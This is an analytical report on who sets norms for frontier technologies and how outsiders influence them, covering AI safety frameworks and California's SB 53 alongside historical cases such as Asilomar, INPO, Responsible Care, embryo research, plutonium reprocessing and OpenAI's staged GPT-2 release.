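# Who sets the norms for a frontier technology, and how outsiders influence them

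## Norms, frontier companies and outsiders

A frontier technology is one whose most advanced versions only a handful of organisations can build. Those organisations usually start before any law covers the work, so they decide for themselves how much to test, what to publish and when to hold back, and later entrants may adopt their choices as normal practice. This happened with recombinant DNA, embryo research, nuclear power and industrial chemicals, and it is happening now with artificial intelligence. How far the builders set the norms for their own conduct, and how far outsiders can change those norms, are empirical questions. The answers matter to researchers, funders and would-be competitors who are deciding whether they have to work at the frontier to influence how others behave there.

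### From norm to law

A norm is a practice that people in a field expect of one another and criticise one another for not following, whether or not a law requires it. This criticism distinguishes a norm from a habit. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) likewise argue in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, an influential account of how norms spread among states, that observers recognise a breach by the disapproval it attracts. A standard is a norm written down precisely enough for others to check compliance. A law adds a public authority that can punish a breach.

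AI safety frameworks travelled most of this distance in about two years. A safety framework is a company's published policy tying dangerous capabilities in its models to the safeguards it promises. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company promises to have stronger protections in place before release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued its first framework in September 2023, when no law required one. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy when it likes, and *Published company policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, up to number 3.4.

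In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That turned the norm into a standard, though a limited one. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, but it was much harder to check whether the framework was any good. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* at one point listed six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

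California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The statute requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from those that don't. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators removed the parts that went furthest beyond existing practice, including an early requirement for a yearly independent audit from 2030. The final text asks each company to describe how it incorporates, among other things, "industry-consensus best practices". The statute therefore enforces publication but leaves much of the framework's content to whatever the industry agrees on.

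### Who is inside and who is outside

A frontier company trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. As of October 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI clearly qualify, and Meta and xAI qualify on most readings. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are close enough to the cutoff that the answer depends on the benchmark. California's statute uses different criteria, and Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, advises developers to check both their models and their revenue against them. A very capable laboratory with few sales could therefore count as frontier because of its models but escape the heavier duties because of its low revenue.

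A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing that model's tests, risks and safeguards. A framework, by contrast, sets out what the company will do about its models in general. An evaluator is a body outside the company that tests its models or checks its safety claims, such as METR or the British government's AI Security Institute.

Evaluators depend on the companies they examine for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments rest on public information and public products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An embedded evaluator, with lasting access inside the company close to that of an employee, would see far more, but would still need the company's permission unless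 a law or contract guaranteed the access.

An outsider is anyone without authority over what a frontier company trains or releases, whether a regulator, a researcher, an evaluator or an advocate. Employees without that authority fall between insiders and outsiders. They know things that outsiders don't, and the company can fire them. SB 53 forbids retaliation against covered employees who report a serious danger to public safety or a violation of the act.

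### How a practice spreads

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field grow so similar: compulsion, imitation under uncertainty, and shared professional training.

Compulsion comes from the organisations a company depends on and from the expectations of the society around it. It can be formal, as with SB 53, or informal, as when a large customer makes a safety practice a condition of doing business.

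Organizations tend to copy one another when nobody knows what works. Copying a respected peer takes little effort and is easy to defend afterwards. Safety frameworks fit this description well, since no company had long experience of linking safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and companies could read their rivals' frameworks. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* examines which investment banks firms chose as advisers on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. It distinguishes copying common practices, copying firms with particular traits, and copying choices that seem to have turned out well. Uncertainty strengthened the first two kinds of copying but not the third. Hiring a banker is very different from securing an AI model, but if the pattern carries over at all, the popularity of a safety practice is weak evidence that it works.

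Professional training makes companies more alike because people who learned the same things carry the same idea of good work from one employer to the next. In Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Powell credits the article with prompting interest in how hiring and staff movement change an industry. AI auditing is a profession still writing its own rules. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors come from evaluators, universities, think tanks and a product-testing firm, proposes tiered accreditation for auditors and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles. If companies later hire from the same pool, they will probably end up with similar practices even without watching each other.

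DiMaggio and Powell left out competition because they wanted an alternative to market-based explanations. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, adds it as a fourth mechanism. Competition is central to a well-known AI strategy called the race to the top, in which a company adopts a safer practice first so that rivals competing for staff, customers and reputation have to copy it. But Beckert's main point is that all four mechanisms can also drive organisations apart. Colonial powers, for instance, had the means to reproduce their home institutions abroad but did not want to extend the same political rights to their subjects. An AI company might likewise respond to a cautious rival by marketing itself as the less restricted alternative.

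Finnemore and Sikkink add the dimension of time. In their account a norm first emerges, then tips, then becomes taken for granted.

For a norm to emerge, committed individuals, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, must persuade a few leading actors. Their example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the Red Cross and to press for the first Geneva Convention. METR has done something comparable for safety frameworks, on a smaller scale. It has written example drafts and offers to talk to any frontier laboratory considering a framework.

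A norm reaches its tipping point when enough actors have adopted it that the rest begin to follow without domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, roughly a third of the states then existing, and some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban on land mines, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 supporting the treaty by December. The Seoul pledge of 2024, which sixteen companies made at once, looks like the nearest AI equivalent.

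The one-third rule does not transfer to a group of five companies, because a third of five is fewer than two. Their other condition, that critical actors adopt the norm, applies better. An actor is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. Britain and France produced land mines, so their support counted for more than that of a country with none. Similarly, a safety practice achieves little if every small developer follows it but the leading one ignores it. A norm can still spread when a powerful actor refuses to join, as the norm against land mines did although the United States stayed out of the ban. Petrova, who studied that treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, even argues that new norms can take off *because* great powers oppose them, when campaigners and leading states actively push for change.

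A norm at the last stage is so familiar that people no longer argue about it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the immunity of medical personnel in war as an example, and they credit professions and repetition with bringing norms to this stage. Few AI practices are that settled. Publishing a system card with a major model comes closest, because a missing card now attracts more comment than a published one. Many norms never reach a tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars had no theory of why tipping happens when it does. Tipping points are therefore hard to predict, though easy to identify afterwards.

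### Five routes for outsiders

Outsiders can change what frontier companies do in at least five ways. This report introduces this five-part division to compare cases and does not base it on any published theory.

Law and market access is the most direct route of influence. A government can require a practice of every company that wants to sell in its territory, so companies based elsewhere must comply or give up those customers. Advocates use this route indirectly, by sponsoring bills. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources, meaning the groups that sponsored it. One law can also become a model for others. Governor Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports. Companies influence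 lawmakers too, and when industry pressure produces policy against the public interest, scholars call the result regulatory capture.

Published information influences norms by changing what other people know. METR listed the signatories that had no framework by comparing their promises with their websites, which required no legal power. Research reports can also inform legislators by giving them findings to cite.

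Some outsiders supply ready-made designs, such as a draft policy, a test or a contract clause, that a company can adopt with little work. Beckert explains that borrowing an existing model saves some of the effort of learning, which is partly why Japan's reformers in the Meiji period took European templates for their army, police and civil law. Whoever writes the template makes many small decisions that a busy adopter may never revisit, so the writer's influence can be large and almost invisible.

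Outsiders can also influence companies by controlling something the companies need, whether staff, customers, money or legitimacy. International lenders influence governments this way when they make credit conditional on reforms. Brundage and colleagues want governments to put similar pressure on AI companies by writing audit requirements into public procurement and requiring suppliers to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks. This pressure is weaker when a company can easily find other customers or recruits.

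Convening means bringing companies together and asking them to commit in each other's presence, as the British and South Korean governments did in Seoul. The host may have no power to punish anyone, but it can make it awkward for a company to stay away. A summit appeals to all three motives that Finnemore and Sikkink name for following a norm others have already adopted: legitimacy, the wish to belong and the wish for esteem.

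### Three claims and how to test them

Three claims recur in arguments about frontier AI. The first is that frontier actors set the norms of their field. The second is that outsiders can change those norms. The third is that an actor that stays out, meaning it chooses not to build, fund or work on the most advanced version of a technology, loses influence over how others build it.

These claims depend on each other more than they seem to. The more outsiders can achieve by the five routes, the less an actor gives up by staying out. Even if frontier companies set norms, one more company might not, because the first two entrants may have settled them before the sixth arrives.

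All three claims are about causes, and the usual evidence for them is that one actor did something and another did the same thing later. Four tests help separate influence from coincidence.

Timing is the weakest evidence of influence, since it can rule influence out but cannot establish it. The final version of an expert report that strongly emphasized transparency came out about a month before State Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 to require published safety protocols. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says that the report "perhaps" gave him the green light, which is about as much as the timing alone can support.

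Similar wording is stronger evidence of influence, especially where two documents share an odd phrase, an unusual structure or a mistake. General similarity proves little, because two frameworks that both discuss biological weapons may simply be addressing the same danger.

The reasons people give for their actions can also be evidence of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that norms prompt people to justify what they do. The United States, for example, explained why it needed to keep land mines in South Korea, and it would not have needed to if there had been no norm against mines. Companies also give reasons in blog posts, testimony and the policies themselves. These reasons are not fully reliable, because a pioneer likes to take credit and a follower may prefer to present a borrowed idea as its own.

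The most telling test of a norm's influence is whether organisations or countries adopted it when doing so required a sacrifice. A country that manufactured landmines gave up more by backing the mine ban than a country that had none. Similarly, an AI company gives up more by delaying a profitable release to honour a policy than by publishing the policy. Organisations often separate their formal structure from what they do day to day, so a rival's example may have changed a company's documents without changing its conduct. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, treats this separation as a central claim of this branch of sociology.

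Even a case that passes several of these tests could have a common cause. Two companies may adopt the same practice because both are reacting to the same thing, such as an alarming test result, a law they expect, or a template from the same evaluator. Companies that published frameworks after Seoul, for example, might have been following Anthropic, or they might have been doing what governments had asked of all of them at once. The frameworks' dates and wording could look much the same in either case.

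The remedy is to look for adopters that the common cause did not reach. The suffrage research that Finnemore and Sikkink rely on takes a similar approach. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Afterwards, countries did so without any such pressure, which points to influence from abroad. But a world war and a series of new constitutions fell within the same twenty years and could also explain the change. For AI, the comparable evidence would be a company that adopted a rival's practice, somewhat to its own disadvantage, before any government or anyone at a summit had asked for it.

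## What historical cases show about other technologies

AI companies have published safety frameworks only since 2023, too short a time to show whether such norms last. Five cases from older technologies offer a longer record. Scientists wrote the first rules for gene splicing, and companies wrote them for nuclear plant management and chemical pollution. In embryo research and the reprocessing of nuclear fuel, the US government held back from the work itself, so those two cases bear on the claim that staying out reduces influence. Four questions apply to each case: who was at the frontier, who wrote the norm, what outsiders changed, and what enforced the result.

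### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined from different sources, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues in California showed in 1973 that the technique worked. At that point, the frontier was a small group of university laboratories, most of which depended on public grants.

In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they lacked, and those that would splice in DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours. Scientists widely accepted this voluntary moratorium, according to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*. The signatories were giving up work that few others were better placed to do, and Berg had already postponed one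 of his own experiments.

The moratorium led to a meeting in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from foreign ones and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people whom the session chairs had picked, people doing or considering the research, and experts on its hazards, but did not seek official government representatives. Ethics and law together made up one of the five subject areas.

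On the last day the participants argued over a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead under conditions that minimised the risk. Almost everyone accepted that each experiment needed both physical containment, such as sealed cabinets, and biological containment, meaning bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some participants had used their free time at the meeting to plan how to build those weaker strains, and the organisers took the near-unanimous vote as a sign that this planning had helped.

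People chosen in this way were unlikely to decide that the work should stop. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that the method promised to revolutionise molecular biology. It contained less on enforcement. The participants never discussed a draft section that applied mainly to American institutions, so the organisers left it out and attached a sketch of how compliance might be monitored.

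The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, enforced the rules through guidelines it issued in June 1976. It modeled them on the Asilomar containment rules, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a laboratory that broke them risked losing its grant. Companies without a grant had no legal duty to follow them.

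Outsiders intervened through local politics. Harvard planned to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a local weekly newspaper ran an exposé. The city council held two packed public hearings in June and July 1976. It then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments the NIH had classified at containment levels P3 and P4, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* recounts. Even the critics used the scientists' categories to define which experiments they wanted stopped.

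The council also created a review board. City manager James Sullivan reported in a letter that some people wanted the board to consist of both supporters and opponents of the research (Sullivan, 1976). The city instead appointed a panel of ordinary citizens and extended the moratorium by another three months while they worked. The citizens recommended letting the research continue under extra conditions. The Cambridge City Council passed the resulting ordinance unanimously in February 1977, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for it (The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*). The ordinance required each institution to write a safety manual, submit it to a new city biohazards committee and train all its laboratory staff.

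The council kept the scientists' norm, made it law within the city, and added local supervision. It later extended regulation to companies that the NIH could not reach. In 1980 it revived the dormant review board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). During the debate that followed, councillor Sandra Graham argued that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves" (The Harvard Crimson, *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*).

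Local rules did not drive the work elsewhere in this case, though opponents of such rules often warn that they will. Cambridge Day, in a retrospective fifty years after the hearings, credits the debate with leading to the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square. That probably gives the debate too much credit, because companies had an obvious reason to settle next to Harvard and MIT whatever the council did. It is hard to say how much harm the rules prevented. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years.

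### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The companies at the frontier were electric utilities, and until then each had behaved like an "island unto itself", as industry officials told the political scientist Joseph Rees. They learned from the accident that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. The title of Rees's 1994 study, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk. Rees treats what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation.

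The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside stricter federal rules. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mostly of utility chief executives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had long believed that it should regulate plants and not people, which left management and training largely open for INPO.

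The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave the fullest public description of INPO's method, which it studied in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years with a team of about twenty. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were volunteers from other utilities. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing up its findings. INPO paid industry salaries, so it did not lose its experts to the companies they inspected.

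Each plant received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 in front of everyone and did not mention the others. About 40 percent of plants got a 1, and no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

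Financial and legal pressure reinforced the embarrassment of a poor grade from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, had access to the grades and charged lower premiums to well-rated sites. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none ever tried. INPO also met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants.

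The shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these parts worked together, though accounts of it differ. The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant. Austin (1988), an executive of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, forwarded the regulator a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, that gives a different sequence. INPO warned the company of declining performance in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant its lowest grade, but the plant kept running. In late 1986 INPO raised the grade slightly, to 4. The NRC ordered the shutdown on 31 March 1987 because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. It learned of this from engineers the utility had hired from General Electric. They had told the plant's management first, without result.

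INPO therefore saw the problems more than two years early but could not stop them alone. Even after the shutdown, Philadelphia Electric at first refused to show INPO its internal investigation. According to Pate, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In January 1988 Pate asked the company to send his findings to its insurer, its co-owners and the head of the NRC. The regulator imposed what NRC (1988) called the largest civil penalty ever for a utility licensee, and several top executives lost their jobs. The oil spill commission reported that the industry took Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's influence, but a fairer reading is that INPO diagnosed the problems, outside engineers with inside access raised the alarm, and the NRC had the power to act.

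Rees's verdict makes INPO's effect on safety seem easier to establish than it is. American plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns in later decades, and their workers received much less radiation. But every American utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC also tightened its oversight after the accident. The oil spill commission claimed only that INPO "does appear to have helped".

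Critics worried that the regulator relied too much on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". INPO also keeps its grades secret from the public, so outsiders cannot check them. The industry now routinely writes documents on nuclear safety. An industry advisory group and INPO staff drafted INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. INPO also wrote one part of NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, in which the United States accounts for its nuclear safety to other governments.

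### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker enforcement. In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian producers launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. The association's members included the industry's largest companies, and their executives wrote the norm. Their motive came from outsiders, as the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government distrust.

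Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, which every member of the association had to adopt. The codes required companies to follow these practices but set no targets for results. For example, a member had to work on "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could choose the amount. Each company graded its own progress once a year and did not need an outside inspector to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for ignoring the codes but had never done so.

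*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care worked. The test was possible because a federal law had required factories to report their toxic chemical releases since 1987. The study used ten years of these reports from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Plants differ in size, product and the danger of what they emit, so raw totals would have been misleading. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, using the inverse of the amount whose accidental release the government treats as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and each narrow branch of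 the industry. A plant's score was its emissions minus that expected amount. A company's score was the average across its plants, weighted by size, and its improvement was the fall in that score from one year to the next.

Companies that joined were larger and better known than those that didn't, and they polluted more than others of their size and sector. The table shows the estimated effect of membership on yearly improvement between 1990 and 1996, with standard errors in brackets. A negative number means that members improved more slowly than non-members.

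| Comparison | Companies | Plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members with similar non-members | −0.045 (0.014) | −0.021 (0.008) |
| The same company or plant in and out of the programme | −0.070 (0.040) | −0.009 (0.021) |

The estimates in the upper row are statistically significant but modest. The 0.045 estimate is about a ninth of the typical variation between companies in a year. The estimates in the lower row are not significant and depend on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up members' progress than that it slowed it down.

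The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. One possible explanation is that membership protected companies from campaigners and regulators, who turned their attention to those outside the programme. Less damaging explanations are that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, or may already have made the cheap improvements. The statistical models explained little of the variation between companies, and the study did not cover accidents or worker safety, on which members may have done better.

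Rees's work on both industries suggests that INPO did better because fewer companies were involved, regulation kept utilities from competing hard, and the NRC was what he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox add that fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, while a chemical company that pollutes mainly damages the industry's reputation. A trade association can defend that reputation through public relations without reducing any pollution. They conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and can see what each company does.

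The oil spill commission viewed Responsible Care more favourably. Drawing on later analysis, it credited the programme's success to executives of leading firms who put pressure on laggards at industry meetings. They may well have done so, but the association was already holding such meetings in the 1990s, and the meetings did not make members' emissions fall any faster. The emissions measurements deserve more weight on this question than the commission's account.

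The programme spread despite its weak results. Chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted a version of it by 2000, as Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report, and other industries copied it. In the United States it also became stricter. When King and Lenox's findings reached the press in 2002, an industry spokesman replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). King later cited a federal report according to which the research played a direct role in improving the programme (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). The research may have helped, but King and Lenox had written before publication that the programme was already moving toward third-party verification. Their study probably strengthened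 people inside the industry who already wanted that change.

### Embryo research in Britain and the United States

In Britain, the physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe developed in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which led to the birth of Louise Brown in July 1978. The Medical Research Council had refused them a grant in 1971, so they relied mostly on private money. Britain later regulated this work more thoroughly than any other country.

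An American body, the Ethics Advisory Board, was the first to write down the well-known fourteen-day limit on embryo research. Federal rules from 1975 required the board to review any proposal for federally funded research on IVF. In May 1979 it concluded that such research could be acceptable if, among other conditions, nobody kept an embryo in the laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation. The health department never acted on this advice and let the board lapse in 1980. Proposals still needed the board's review, so federal funding became impossible even though nobody had banned it. Congress removed the review requirement in 1993, but since 1996 the yearly health budget has included the Dickey–Wicker amendment, which bars federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos.

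Britain also chose the same fourteen-day limit, and enforced it. In 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the limit and a licensing authority backed by criminal law. One member, the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, supplied much of the scientific reasoning for the limit. At about fourteen days a line called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Three of the sixteen members opposed embryo research altogether, and for a while Parliament seemed to agree with them. In 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 to advance a bill that would have banned the research, but the bill ran out of time.

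The research council and the doctors' professional college then set up a voluntary licensing body, partly to show that the field could govern itself while Parliament decided what to do. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 replaced this body with a public regulator, which began licensing in August 1991. Using a human embryo without a licence became a crime, and keeping one past the limit carries up to ten years in prison. The Act covers private clinics as well as public laboratories. Scientists at the frontier had shaped the norm, a committee led by a philosopher made it acceptable to the public, and Parliament made it law.

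Private fertility clinics were less regulated in America than in Britain, and some people attribute this to American abstention. A federal law of 1992 requires American clinics to report their success rates, but the main consequence of refusing is that the government publishes the clinic's name. British clinics need a licence, and from the start the regulator limited them to transferring three embryos at a time, while American doctors had only professional guidelines. In 2008 a California doctor transferred twelve embryos to one patient, who gave birth to octuplets. The state medical board revoked his licence in 2011, more than two years after the birth.

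The refusal to fund research does not explain this difference well. Grant conditions bind only those who take the grant, and a clinic funded by patients' fees could have done without one. A government can also refuse to take part in a technology and still regulate those who do. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 prohibited destructive embryo research, but it also forbade doctors to transfer more than three embryos in a cycle. The United States lacked a licensing law, which Congress could have passed without funding any experiments. The most plausible cause of both failures is the dispute over abortion, which blocked the funding and also made legislators reluctant to legislate on the subject.

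By abstaining, the government did lose influence over the research itself. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998 with support from the company Geron. The NIH would normally have written the rules for such research, but the National Academies, a private institution that advises the government, wrote guidelines in 2005 that many universities adopted voluntarily. California attached its own conditions to the $3 billion of state money it had committed to the field.

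### Plutonium reprocessing

Reprocessing means dissolving used reactor fuel to separate the plutonium in it, which can power reactors or bombs. American scientists had developed the standard method for the weapons programme, and by the mid-1970s private companies were building a large commercial plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

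In October 1976 President Gerald Ford announced that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing spent nuclear fuel as necessary and inevitable. He asked other countries to stop exporting the technology for at least three years. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refused federal support for the Barnwell plant. Both presidents hoped that American restraint would strengthen the case for restraint elsewhere. Carter added that he was not trying to impose his will on Japan, France, Britain and Germany, which had less oil of their own and already had reprocessing plants.

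None of the three biggest programmes followed the example. France expanded its complex at La Hague in Normandy, opening one large plant in 1990 and another in 1994. Foreign utilities helped pay for the first. Britain held a hundred-day public inquiry in 1977 into a proposed plant at Windscale. The judge who ran it, Roger Parker, heard the argument about nuclear proliferation and rejected it. Parliament approved the plant in 1978, and it ran from 1994 to 2018.

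Japan had less freedom because it needed American consent to reprocess the American fuel its reactors used. In September 1977 the two governments agreed that Japan could start a small plant at Tokai, within limits on time and quantity. Japan began building a much larger plant at Rokkasho in 1993, but its owner has postponed completion more than two dozen times.

American policy had more effect on exports. France dropped a planned sale of a reprocessing plant to South Korea in 1976 and withdrew from a contract with Pakistan in 1978. The main supplier countries published guidelines in 1978 that urged restraint in selling such technology. But the Korean sale collapsed before Ford's announcement, and in both cases the United States had pressed the buyer or the seller hard. It could do this because other countries depended on it for fuel, reactors, credit and military protection. Its own abstention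 from reprocessing may have made the request look less hypocritical, but there is little sign that abstention alone changed a decision.

There is also little sign that the United States gave up a valuable position by deferring commercial reprocessing. President Ronald Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but no company came forward, because uranium was cheap and the plants were expensive. Germany abandoned its large project in 1989, and Britain closed its plant when the orders ran out. These later retreats look like responses to cost rather than belated imitation of Carter. The case cannot show what would happen to a country that left the whole nuclear business, because the United States stayed out of only one stage and remained a leading supplier in the others.

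### Hindsight and the comparison with AI

These five cases cannot show how often frontier actors set lasting norms or how often outsiders change them, because all five are famous. Historians write about norms that succeed, fail spectacularly or cause a public fight. They have little to write about when scientists ignore a proposal or a trade association's code quietly lapses.

Historical cases can disprove sweeping claims. The Cambridge case shows that people with no scientific authority can add binding conditions to frontier research, and the reprocessing case shows that a leading country's restraint need not spread. It is much harder to identify which feature of a case mattered. INPO and Responsible Care differed in the number of companies, the amount of competition, the presence of inspectors, the insurer and the power of the regulator, so comparing the two cannot show which of these differences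 mattered. The King and Lenox study comes closest to a causal test because it includes non-members and several years of data from before the programme began, but companies still chose whether to join.

AI is more like nuclear power than chemicals in the number of firms involved. There are few enough frontier companies that their heads could meet each year to hear their grades read out, and people designing the planned standards body for AI companies might reasonably study INPO. But American utilities mostly had local monopolies, so they could lend each other staff and discuss each other's weaknesses without competing for the same customers. AI companies compete for customers, researchers and investment, which makes them more like chemical producers in that respect. The oil spill commission had the same worry about copying INPO, noting that oil companies might not want competitors to see proprietary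 technology and would need assurances about antitrust law.

Commercial stakes were also lower at the start of the DNA case. Berg and his colleagues were university scientists, and Genentech, the field's first well-known company, was founded in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. AI developers already had paying customers and investors when they wrote their first safety frameworks. A voluntary pause among academics who hoped to resume within a year or two is weak evidence about what companies with a product ready to sell would do. It is also weak evidence about the case for joining the AI frontier, which depends on how much one more commercial competitor could change.

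The greatest difference between AI and these earlier technologies may be speed. Nearly two years passed between the Berg letter and the NIH guidelines, and thirteen between Louise Brown's birth and the first statutory licences. Peach Bottom's shutdown came more than two years after INPO's first warning, but it was still the same plant. An AI company can release several generations of models in two years, so an inspector on INPO's schedule would often be grading a system that customers no longer used.

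## What company documents show about how practices spread

AI companies publish their policies, number the versions and often leave the old ones online, so anyone can check who adopted a practice first and how the wording changed as others took it up. The documents are much weaker evidence of why a company acted. Both points apply to two decisions OpenAI made about publication before any company had a safety framework.

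### GPT-2 and GPT-4

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text convincingly for several paragraphs. Researchers often released a trained model along with the paper describing it, but OpenAI released only a small version, with about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). It feared people would use the full version for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and hoped to start a discussion about what AI researchers should publish. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

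Some researchers followed OpenAI's example. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a system that could write and detect fake news, and at first gave the largest version only to researchers who applied for it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would release his copy. In June 2019 he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He argued that if people routinely undid laboratories' decisions to hold models back, laboratories would find it harder to hold back a model that was really dangerous. Leahy gave up some attention and credit, although his copy turned out to be weaker than the original.

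Other developers did not follow OpenAI's example in withholding GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model in August 2019, before OpenAI released the original. In October, Google researchers released every size of their T5 model, up to 11 billion parameters. Gokaslan and Cohen still justified their release, arguing that GPT-2 was so easy to reproduce that withholding it gave little protection. Their need to justify themselves suggests that OpenAI had started a norm, but a weak one.

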